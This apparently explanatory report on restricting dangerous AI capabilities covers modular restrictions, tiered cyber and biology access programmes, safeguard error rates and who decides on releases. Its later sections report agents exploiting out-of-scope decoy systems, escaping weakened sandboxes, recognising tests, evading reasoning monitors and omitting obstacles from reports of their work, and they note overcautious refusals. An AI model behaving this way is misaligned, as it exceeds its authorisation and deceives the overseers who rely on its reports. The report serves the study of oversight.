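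The model's usefulness has no similar protection. Suppose the model prefers the right answer to a history question by a margin of 10 points. A biology or chemistry restriction alone reduces the margin by 6, to 4, so the model still answers correctly. Together they reduce it by 12, and the model gets the question wrong. If this happened on every history question, two restrictions that were harmless separately would together reduce the model's history score from 100% to zero.

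Vanagas and colleagues use this argument to prove that testing restrictions separately cannot give any useful limit on the damage they do together. They also observed the problem in a model called SmolLM2, where none of three restrictions alone changed the combined score in subjects such as philosophy, history and law by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1 points. A company would therefore have to test every combination it planned to offer, even if each restriction had passed its own tests.

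### Suppression on new questions

A search through so many configurations will find some that look good only because they happen to suit the test questions. Vanagas and colleagues therefore used half of their questions to choose the configurations and looked at the results on the other half only once.

The restricted subjects came from a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, on which guessing would score 25%. The table gives results for the main model, Qwen3-1.7B.

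| Restricted subject | Unrestricted accuracy on new questions | Drop on search questions | Drop on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 65.1% | 7.5 points | 3.8 points |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 16.0 points | 5.3 points |
| Cybersecurity | 41.6% | 3.4 points | None (accuracy rose by 1.0 point) |

The effect on biology fell by about half on new questions, and the effect on chemistry fell by two-thirds. In SmolLM2, the chemistry restriction raised accuracy on new chemistry questions by about four points. Rauba and colleagues used a similar kind of search, so their success with chemistry and biology may also be smaller on new questions.

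The remaining suppression was far too small to keep dangerous knowledge from anyone. A user with the biology restriction would still get correct answers to about 61% of the new questions. Vanagas and colleagues count a capability as unavailable only when accuracy is close to guessing, and none of these restrictions brought accuracy near that level.

Probes suggested that the small reductions mostly reflected a loss of information rather than withheld answers, although the chemistry probe was too weak to provide much evidence by itself. This is encouraging for the mechanism, but removing a tenth of the model's advantage over guessing still leaves most of the capability in place.

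Stronger restrictions also reduce general ability more. The researchers wanted to keep perplexity, their measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, within 10% of its original value. They found no cybersecurity restriction that met this limit, and combining the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity restrictions raised perplexity by 37%.

One practical advantage of the method over secret keys is that a developer can add it to a finished model. Adapting and testing one of these models took about 45 hours on single specialised chips. But the method protects only a model that the company hosts, and Vanagas and colleagues leave open how well it would withstand users who adapt their questions to get around it.

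It is hard to say how these methods would perform in a leading model. The largest model in the tests of secret keys had 650 million weights, the least-privilege models had about a billion or fewer, and Vanagas and colleagues' models had 1.7 billion. Most of the restricted skills were also harmless stand-ins, such as Spanish, invented biographies and ordinary school subjects, although Vanagas and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. El Feghali and colleagues warn that larger models may leak private skills in ways that did not appear in small ones.

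### When people pool their answers

Restrictions on individual users are weaker if those users can cooperate. The engineer in the example can send his virology question to the researcher, who asks the model and passes on the answer. Vanagas and colleagues prove that, on any subject, a group can do at least as well as the member with the most access to it. No choice of access settings can prevent this, because each person uses only their own access.

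The developer can still try to block a subject that nobody in the group may use. Suppose neither the researcher nor the engineer is allowed chemistry, but the company restricts it by turning down one dial for her and a different dial for him. The join takes the higher level on each dial, so it turns both back up and restores the full model. So showing that chemistry is unavailable to each of them does not show that it is unavailable at the join.

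Vanagas and colleagues require developers to test the join directly, with both dials turned up. Two people might combine partial answers into something neither could get alone, and the join gives the developer a definite configuration to test. The standard is cautious, because people who exchange finished answers are not running the model in that configuration, and the proof does not show that they could do as well as someone who was.

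The joins in the experiments kept almost none of the original restrictions. Three of the four joins were identical to the unrestricted model because the configurations they combined turned down different dials. The fourth, which combined the biology and chemistry configurations, reduced accuracy on new questions by only 3.0 points in biology and 1.2 in chemistry.

A company could reduce this problem by turning down the same dials for everyone barred from a subject, because those dials would then stay down in the join. It would still have no technical way to stop the researcher from sharing virology answers she is allowed to receive, so it would have to choose its users carefully and watch for signs that they are asking on someone else's behalf.

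## Who may use a dangerous capability

A company that restricts an AI model's virology capabilities has to work out which applicants are vaccine researchers and which are attackers, whether it uses a removable module, a secret key or a simple filter. Managed access means giving people a restricted capability only after checking their identity and purpose. By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were limiting access to their strongest cybersecurity models this way. Most of the practical evidence therefore comes from cybersecurity, though much of the reasoning also applies to virology.

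A researcher applying for a virology tier would first prove her identity, perhaps with an identity document and a live video check. The company would then ask what she wanted the model for and confirm that her institute exists, employs her and does that kind of work. If satisfied, it would assign her a tier that covered her project and as little else as possible. While she used the model, the company would watch for requests that did not fit her stated purpose and revoke her access if it found abuse.

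Each step makes up for a weakness in the one before. A passport shows who a user is but not what she plans to do, and she could lie if asked. Monitoring may expose the lie, but this helps only if the company can revoke her access. Revocation works only for models that the company hosts, and although it stops her future requests, she keeps the answers she has already received.

### Three proposals

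In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) objects that ordinary filters guess a user's purpose from the request, which an attacker can word however he likes. An attacker can also split a forbidden question into several ordinary ones, such as which viral features human antibodies recognise. A company cannot refuse those questions without also refusing students and researchers.

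Wybitul instead proposes judging the answer and the user separately. A classifier assigns each answer to a risk category, and the system checks whether the user has the credential that category requires. At first, everyday questions and general programming would need no credential, while advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require a third party to confirm that the user belongs to an institution. The system would block a clearly restricted answer and tell the user which credential was missing. In doubtful cases it would answer but keep a record for review. It would refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone.

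The classifier could also be part of the model. Developers would use gradient routing to train a small virology module with a gate that opens when the model needs that knowledge, and the gate's opening would trigger the check on the user. In Roland and colleagues' design, by contrast, each module is on or off before the user asks anything. A built-in classifier should be harder to fool than a small separate filter, which may be less capable than the model it monitors. But this part of the proposal is theoretical, and Wybitul leaves the final choice of categories and credentials to later work.

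Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) are more concerned with who gets a powerful model first. Their approach, differential access, controls access to models that can hack so that defenders gain more from them than attackers. A developer assesses how dangerous the model is, how important each group of defenders is, and how safely each could use the model. It might promote a low-risk tool to everyone, manage access to a riskier one, and give only a few users the most dangerous. For example, some hospitals may lack the staff to run a powerful model safely, so the developer could give it to a security firm that protects many of them.

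In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a 2026 IAPS memo, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that giving defenders access to AI models achieves little unless they also have the money and expertise to build the models into their daily work. They recommend that the US government negotiate access for federal agencies and critical infrastructure, and use the models to repair software that only the government maintains.

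The third proposal is for biology. Jaime Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), supports tiered access to both powerful biological models and the data developers need to train them. NTI has published a framework for the models but has not yet defined its risk tiers. Yassif would leave existing information about infectious diseases on the internet, because withdrawing it would probably fail and could harm public health work. The controls on data would apply to the much larger datasets that laboratories will produce in the coming years. It is still unclear whether the controls should cover only data on human pathogens or a wider range of biology.

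These proposals place the check at different points. Wybitul's system can allow or refuse each answer separately, which suits a general-purpose chatbot. Differential access involves selecting organisations and encouraging them to use the model. NTI's data controls would apply before a dangerous model exists, so they could also hinder an attacker who wanted to train one.

### OpenAI's tiers for cybersecurity

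OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April it added further tiers for people willing to prove they were cybersecurity defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* that the expansion would cover thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. People in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a less restricted version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned for defensive work.

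The programme is now also called Daybreak. The table summarises the tiers OpenAI described in November 2026. An exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of a software flaw, and penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

| Access | Who can get it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary users, depending on their plan | General models, including GPT-6 Astra, with standard safeguards |
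| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, for work such as analysing malware and checking patches, but no change for Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on Astra, and a specialised model called GPT-5.6 Cyber, for penetration testing and writing exploits |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with separate approval | The newest specialised model |

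Individual applicants for Blue must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, verify their identity and register a physical security key. Organisations must describe their security work and the account they expect to use. Neither meeting these requirements nor signing a commercial contract guarantees approval. OpenAI also weighs the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

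OpenAI announced the newest model in *GPT‑6 Cyber* on 5 November. It is a variant of Astra, and OpenAI rates it "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety policy, according to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*. Companies that want it must pass a review of their security practices, use managed devices and give staff as few permissions as possible. Individual researchers can get it only by invitation, after checks on their identity and professional standing.

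Even Red users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers. Some safeguards also stay on for them. After approval, the model's behaviour changes only when someone enables Daybreak for the work in question, so an employee with permission to write exploits can keep the standard safeguards for everything else.

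Daybreak covers only cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, a list of the company's safety documents, also has an entry for a model called GPT-Rosalind-6, but the entry does not specify who may use the model.

### Anthropic's one model with two levels of safeguards

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a short list of organisations, warning that the model could greatly reduce the expertise people need to find and exploit software flaws. These organisations got the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. The first partners included Microsoft, Google and Apple, and Anthropic announced about 150 more in June.

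Later that month Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with protections that allowed its public release. Anthropic offered existing Mythos users an upgrade to the less restricted Mythos 5. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable would refuse some legitimate security work (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*).

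Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, share an underlying model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's classifiers block penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology, so a user who is wrongly blocked loses only the difference between the two models. But a user who got past the classifiers could use much of the capability that Mythos users have.

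In October, Anthropic reorganised access to the less restricted models into three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Each tier includes Mythos 5.1 and later models. Users in higher tiers face fewer blocks but have to pass stricter checks. Individuals can get Defense Access, which covers work such as malware analysis and responding to break-ins, but Red Team Access, which covers penetration testing, is only for organisations, according to a Korean summary (*Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편*, 2026). The vaccine researcher would apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program.

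By 1 December, verified security teams in the US public sector could also use Mythos 5.2 in Amazon's government cloud, as unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported.

Business customers can also use Mythos without joining the verification programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether someone has fixed them. They get the model's findings on their code, which is probably safer than letting them ask the model for anything they want.

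### How often the safeguards are wrong

A filter can let a dangerous request through or block a harmless one, and the second error is hard to avoid when attackers are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and a filter catches 99% of attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. In 10,000 requests, it would block about 100 harmless ones and one from an attacker. Checking users in advance helps because the company can relax the filter for people who are very unlikely to be attackers.

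SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tests 52 models for both errors in biology, using 542 questions written by 15 experts. A model should refuse 249 of the questions no matter who asks, and answer another 149 only for verified researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless, though some come close to a dangerous subject.

Models refused anywhere from under 10% to almost 100% of the questions that should not be answered for the public. The best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Wrongful refusals were less common. Most models answered nearly all the harmless questions, and the worst answered 75%. The questions that cautious models wrongly refused were mostly close to the dangerous ones, so a clearer boundary might prevent many of these errors.

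The results changed during the three months SecureBio was finishing the work. After Google added a safeguard, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost 30% more of the dangerous questions and answered as many harmless ones as before. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became more permissive. A regulator who relied on a single test before release could therefore be wrong about the product a few months later.

BioTIER measures what the public gets, so it does not show whether verified researchers receive the answers meant for them. It also leaves out attempts to trick a model into answering, so its scores might understate what a determined attacker could get.

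OpenAI has published figures on how often its models complete advanced cybersecurity requests, such as combining several exploits into one attack, at different access tiers. The Next Web reports a rate of 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards, 2.0% for the same model through Daybreak Blue, and 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red. For such requests, Blue gives verified defenders almost no more capability than the public already has.

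The Next Web attributes the jump to 95% to the model's willingness to answer. That probably explains most of it, but OpenAI says it also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at finding unknown flaws and developing exploits. The top tier therefore differs from the others in ability as well as in refusals. Atom Heart Magazine reports that GPT-6 Cyber complied with 96% of requests to develop exploits and 97% of requests for red teaming (simulated attacks).

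Anthropic's figures are harder to interpret. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Help Net Security also reports the company's claim that the safeguards are as robust as before. If that is true, and users were asking for similar things, more than half of the earlier version's blocks were unnecessary. But Anthropic's comparison does not show what share of the remaining blocks are mistakes.

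Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it rejected, how long applicants waited or how many verified users abused their access. The missing abuse figures are the most serious gap, because completion rates measure only how freely the model helps people who have passed the checks, not whether the checks keep attackers out.

### Identity and intent

An applicant with a real name, a real employer and a clean record can still plan an attack. A penetration tester's daily work looks much like a criminal's, except that the owner of the target has agreed to it. The model usually has no access to that agreement. Wybitul accepts that credentials are only a proxy for the context of a request.

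One reply is that an attacker who has given his real name has more to lose. Under OpenAI's published terms, organisations that join its programme accept contractual obligations and make formal statements about their use. Companies can also monitor users after approving them. OpenAI says it combines trained refusals, classifiers that screen activity, and later searches for abuse. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data. These measures should deter a professional with a career to protect, but they would do much less to deter an employee of a hostile government.

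Identity checks also don't stop an AI agent from exceeding its instructions. In one OpenAI test, agents came across decoy systems outside their assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited them in 49.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Cyber in 5.51% and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%, according to Atom Heart Magazine. GPT-6 Cyber never did so when given explicit safety instructions.

Anthropic reports a similar improvement in tests that mostly required escaping a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used logins or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. But Help Net Security notes that Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The results are an encouraging sign about the models' training, but they aren't evidence that identity checks work.

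### Shared and stolen accounts

An attacker who fails the checks can try to use the account of someone who passed them, so the companies have concentrated on making logins harder to steal. OpenAI disables passwords and texted codes for individual Daybreak users. They must sign in with a security key or a passkey (a login credential stored on their devices). For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also checks that requests through its programming interface come from approved internet addresses. Anthropic has told Defense Access users to adopt phishing-resistant sign-in methods and to stop using API keys (long passwords for programs) by 15 December 2026.

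These are good defences against a stolen password. They are weaker against someone who takes over the researcher's computer after she has signed in, and they do not help if she willingly passes on answers, which is the pooling problem again. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt add that a small group of privileged users is an attractive target. One careless partner or contractor with access can compromise the model's security, so each new organisation that a company admits adds some risk.

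### Defenders who are left out

This conflicts with fairness, because the organisations that can satisfy strict security checks often need the least help. Glasswing began with 12 large technology firms, and Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved. They also estimate that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models, which is another barrier for organisations such as a water company with thousands of devices to check.

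Independent researchers can apply for OpenAI's Blue tier but not its Red one. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some researchers complain Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The 2.0% completion rate supports their complaint, at least for the GPT-5.6 generation and for tasks that involve building an attack. OpenAI can reasonably answer that most defensive work does not require building one.

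Foreign defenders have often had to wait. By November 2026, about seven months after the first Glasswing partners got Mythos, India's national computer emergency team, CERT-In, had only recently received it. CERT-In was reluctant to use the model fully because that would mean sending sensitive government data to a company's servers abroad. The Indian Express reports that it ran only small experiments. Keeping no record of what users do could ease this concern, but it would make abuse harder for the company to detect.

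Both companies have responded by widening access. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists among its users NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry. Most of these are allies of the United States, so this access does little for defenders elsewhere. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers subsidies to non-profits, critical infrastructure and the volunteers who maintain open-source software, but does not guarantee that applicants will get the money or the models.

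Anthropic sends engineers to help protect equipment such as power grids and water systems, and it offers free scans to open-source projects (Anthropic, 2026). The scans may be the better model for small defenders, because Anthropic can give a volunteer a list of flaws in her own software without trusting her with an account that can find flaws in anyone's.

### Companies as judges

AI companies now help decide which security firms can offer the best protection, and a firm they turn down could lose customers to a competitor they accept. Axios describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. Selective access also lets the companies sell models they consider too dangerous to release to everyone, so they have a commercial interest in whom they admit.

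Decisions about access can also involve offensive uses. The Financial Times reported in June that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations, according to The Indian Express. A foreign government might therefore reasonably doubt that the company is a neutral judge of who should have the model.

Wybitul suggests that companies publish the requirements in advance and that third parties do the checking. OpenAI publishes many of its requirements, but an applicant cannot easily tell whether she has shown enough "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The process would be fairer if companies published their reasons for rejections and allowed appeals, although attackers could use detailed reasons to learn how to pass.

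Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt would give the government a larger role because it has classified intelligence about threats and knows which systems the country depends on. This would help fill gaps in the companies' knowledge but would do little for Indian defenders. A government that also attacks other countries' computers has reasons to keep some flaws secret.

### How long a tier keeps a capability scarce

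Managed access loses most of its value once anyone can download a model with the same ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the time before this a "defender's window". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that open-weight models lag by a year, but more recent estimates are shorter. SecureBio estimates around four months, and Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt put Chinese models, many of which have open weights, three to seven months behind American ones.

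Neither of the newer figures measures hacking alone, and a model can match another on general tests while being worse at finding software flaws. If the newer figures roughly apply to hacking, open-weight models as good as Mythos Preview would have appeared between July and November 2026. On the older estimate, they would appear around April 2027. Theft or distillation could make them appear sooner.

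A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite a UK government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities are doubling every four months. If that pace holds, then

closed models' lead = 2<sup>lag in months ÷ 4</sup>

With a four-month lag, the closed models are twice as capable on this measure; with seven months, about 3.4 times; and with a year, eight times. Companies that keep releasing better models can therefore always have something scarce in their top tier. But each capability leaves that tier after the same few months, so the newest model's lead does not stop an attacker who needs only an older capability.

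Defenders also get less than the full window, because the window starts when the company first releases the restricted model. An organisation that waits seven months for access has no head start if the lag is seven months or less. CERT-In may have been in roughly that position with Mythos.

The more flaws defenders repair before the window closes, the more useful it is. Some of the organisations in Anthropic's pilot programme reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. They counted these themselves, and unwire.hk points out that Anthropic did not publish how serious the flaws were or how many had been fixed. In October, Anthropic acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Repairs are particularly difficult for hospitals and utilities, which often cannot shut down their systems to install them.

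The evidence from Firefox is more detailed. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, told Help Net Security that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler flaws to find. Attackers with a later open-weight model cannot use flaws Mozilla has already fixed. But the engineer also said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox. Early access has probably made the browser safer against models of the same strength but left flaws for stronger ones to find.

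Biology has no close equivalent to a software patch. A few months of early access might help a laboratory start work on a vaccine, but it would not protect a population the way an update protects a browser. A short lag is therefore a greater problem for a virology tier, especially when even the most cautious open-weight model refuses fewer than half of the dangerous questions. Yassif's data controls could last longer, because a competitor trying to copy a biological model's ability would first have to get the data or repeat the laboratory work that produced it.

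## Who decides that a capability may be switched on

Someone has to decide that a virology tier should exist before a company can check whether a vaccine researcher qualifies for it. A company makes this choice when it starts training a model, again when its staff begin to use the model, and again when it sells access. A regulator could step in at any of these points, but so far companies have made most of the decisions.

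People control the tiers only if four conditions hold:

1. They can tell which tier a system has reached.
2. They have the authority to hold it there.
3. They have reason to use that authority, even when it costs them money or a lead over competitors.
4. They can reverse the step if they allow it and it goes badly.

Human control over a capability can fail at any one of several steps, even when the others work. Testers may miss a dangerous ability, since a low score shows only that their methods did not bring it out. An engineer who does find one may have no power to stop the launch. The chief executive has that power but may be under pressure from investors and a rival a few months behind. If the company launches the model, it can later withdraw it from its own servers, but it cannot recall published weights or answers that users have already received.

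### Risk tiers run by regulators

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) would have governments decide whether a capability may be switched on. FLI assigns systems to Risk Tiers 0 to 3 by how many of three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) they have to a high degree, and to Tier 4 by computing power alone.

| Tier | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
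| 1 | Nothing | National authorities audit the system's safety, including attacks by testers with and without access to its inner workings |
| 2 | The company registers with its national authority | National authorities approve the company's estimate that the risk of major harm is below a permitted level |
| 3 | The national authority approves a safety and security plan | National authorities certify a mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications, including a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
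| 4 | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

For Tier 2, FLI takes nuclear power as its model. US operators have to give the government a study estimating the yearly risk of a meltdown at below one in a million, and an AI company would have to produce a similar estimate for major harm. For Tier 3, the company would have to prove, among other things, that the system will never resist being turned off. FLI calls today's neural networks unverifiable, so Tier 3 would effectively ban such systems until companies found a different way to build them. Like Aguirre, FLI hopes AI will soon help supply the proofs.

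The ban might already apply to products on sale. GPT-6 Astra is general, matches experts at many tasks and can carry out long tasks with little supervision, so by FLI's definitions it probably belongs in Tier 3.

Under this proposal, the authority in a company's own country would have to approve training a Tier 3 system, and the authority in every country where people could use the system would have to approve its deployment. A country could keep the system off its own market but could not stop a company from building it abroad.

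Knowing the tier in time would be harder, because the authority has to approve a Tier 3 plan before training starts, and developers discover much of what a model can do only by testing the finished model. A company could predict the tier from its previous model, but it would have an incentive to predict Tier 2 to avoid needing Tier 3 approval.

### Limits on computing power

A limit on computing power avoids this problem, because a company knows how much computation it plans to use before it starts. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024) proposed one limit on the total computation used to train a neural network and another on how fast the network runs. Aguirre wanted governments to set both limits near the level of the leading systems of the time, such as GPT-4, which took roughly 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train.

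Aguirre concedes that nobody knows at what level people would lose control. He argues for stopping early because stopping gets harder with time. Once a company has spent a fortune on a powerful system, the company will be under great pressure to use it, and others will try to steal it. Some systems, such as one trained to break out of confinement, may also be dangerous before anyone releases them. He therefore considers it risky to build a system first and decide afterwards whether it is safe.

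FLI's cap of 10<sup>27</sup> operations is 100 times GPT-4's level. Aguirre estimated that the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 100 million in ten years, which is about 6.3 times a year. At that rate,

years from GPT-4's level to the cap = log(100) ÷ log(6.3) ≈ 2.5

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so on this trend the largest runs would have reached the cap in the second half of 2025. This is an extrapolation and does not show that any company has passed the cap. But a government that adopted the cap now might be requiring companies to make their largest runs smaller.

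The speed limit is meant to keep people involved in what a system does. Aguirre imagines a company in which everyone works 100 times faster than the chief executive, who would approve decisions she had no time to understand. He estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second to process text at human speed. FLI's limit of 10<sup>20</sup> is at least 10,000 times higher, which seems very loose by Aguirre's own standard. A system could also reach that limit by answering thousands of customers at once at ordinary speed, so operations per second alone do not measure how fast it thinks.

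Computation is also an imperfect measure of danger. Better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computation, and Aguirre relies on this when he argues that people would still get most of AI's benefits under a cap. Developers can also start from an existing model, which takes much less computation than training one from scratch. AlphaFold used only about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, so a narrow model that designed viruses could be far below any cap that still allowed today's chatbots. Compute caps are much better suited to preventing loss of control over very capable general systems than to keeping virology capabilities from attackers.

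### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" ratings for models' capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to help build better AI). In the version published in April 2025, a model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. An internal group of specialists advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision.

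OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without similar safeguards, provided it announced the change and judged that the overall risk would not rise much. In August 2026 the company said it planned to update the framework again, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach*.

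Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were not good enough for a model's capabilities. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

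A serious argument for this change is that if one careful company stops while the others continue, the most advanced model will soon belong to someone less careful. But the leading US companies are often only a few months apart, so a company that pauses only when it has a significant lead may rarely have to pause.

| Scheme | What sets the level | Who holds the switch | What happens at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
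| Risk Tiers 0 to 4 | Three properties of the system, plus computing power | National authorities, with an international agreement for Tier 4 | Nobody may train or deploy the system |
| Compute limits | Computation in training and speed of running | Governments that coordinate with one another | Nobody may exceed the limit |
| Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's tests of dangerous abilities | OpenAI's leadership | Work continues if OpenAI judges its safeguards to be adequate |
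| Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Anthropic's own assessments of risk | Anthropic | The company decides, without a firm pledge to pause |

### Decisions about releases in 2026

The US government influenced one model release in June by making a request. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration wanted OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with access approved customer by customer. OpenAI limited the first release. A request can work because a large company has many reasons to stay on good terms with its government. But officials who make a request do not have to publish a threshold or offer an appeal, and the next administration may not make such requests.

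On August 7, OpenAI decided that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity under the company's own thresholds. It then applied its strictest security rules to Astra and kept a significant number of training and testing jobs paused until it could move them to safer environments. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release and kept its largest planned run on hold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety work, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026).

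The hold was short. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*, and confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. The phased release began on 3 September, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*. By 4 September, Astra was reaching Business and Pro customers, according to Hall (2026) in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. The release began 27 days after the first warning.

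The first three conditions largely held in this case, because OpenAI's staff noticed the ability before release, had the authority to act and used it despite some drawbacks. OpenAI could also withdraw the model, because it hosts it. But the Critical rating, the highest in the framework, changed only the terms on which people got the model. The release decision rested on how well OpenAI thought its own safeguards worked, so no finding about capability alone would have ruled out a release.

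It is also not entirely clear who inside OpenAI makes that judgement. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had dissolved the central team that assessed severe risks. According to ETV Bharat, a spokesperson denied this and said research leaders for each risk area reported to the head of safety.

In late September OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This is the clearest example from 2026 of a company giving up a finished product for safety. The fault was in the model's behavior, so a capability threshold would not have caught it.

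OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November. In OpenAI's tests, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment, but its reports on its work were more likely to leave out obstacles it had run into, which is close to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. Because the tests compared it with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 may still be better than the shelved GPT-6.1. OpenAI says it is investigating the omissions. Bloomberg notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The timing doesn't prove anything about OpenAI's motives, but it shows how much money can depend on a launch.

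OpenAI gave the public less help with hacking from GPT-6.2 Astra than from GPT-6 Astra, even though the newer model was better at it. In an internal test on known flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI tightened the default restrictions and accepted that the new model would be less useful for permitted security work. A company can therefore keep a public tier unchanged, or lower it, while the underlying model improves.

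A system's tier is getting harder to determine, however. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra gave more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that such monitoring has little value where it matters most, or soon will. He accepts that, for now, monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

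### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic held back a model at an earlier stage, before training it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said Anthropic might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). No incident had prompted the decision, and the company was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety work (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). It also put off the general release of some advanced models until it could better detect and prevent misuse (Business Today, *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*).

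Nine months earlier Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, so the delay shows that a company can hold back without a rule requiring it to. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that outsiders cannot check the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training begins, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company also kept selling new models, releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

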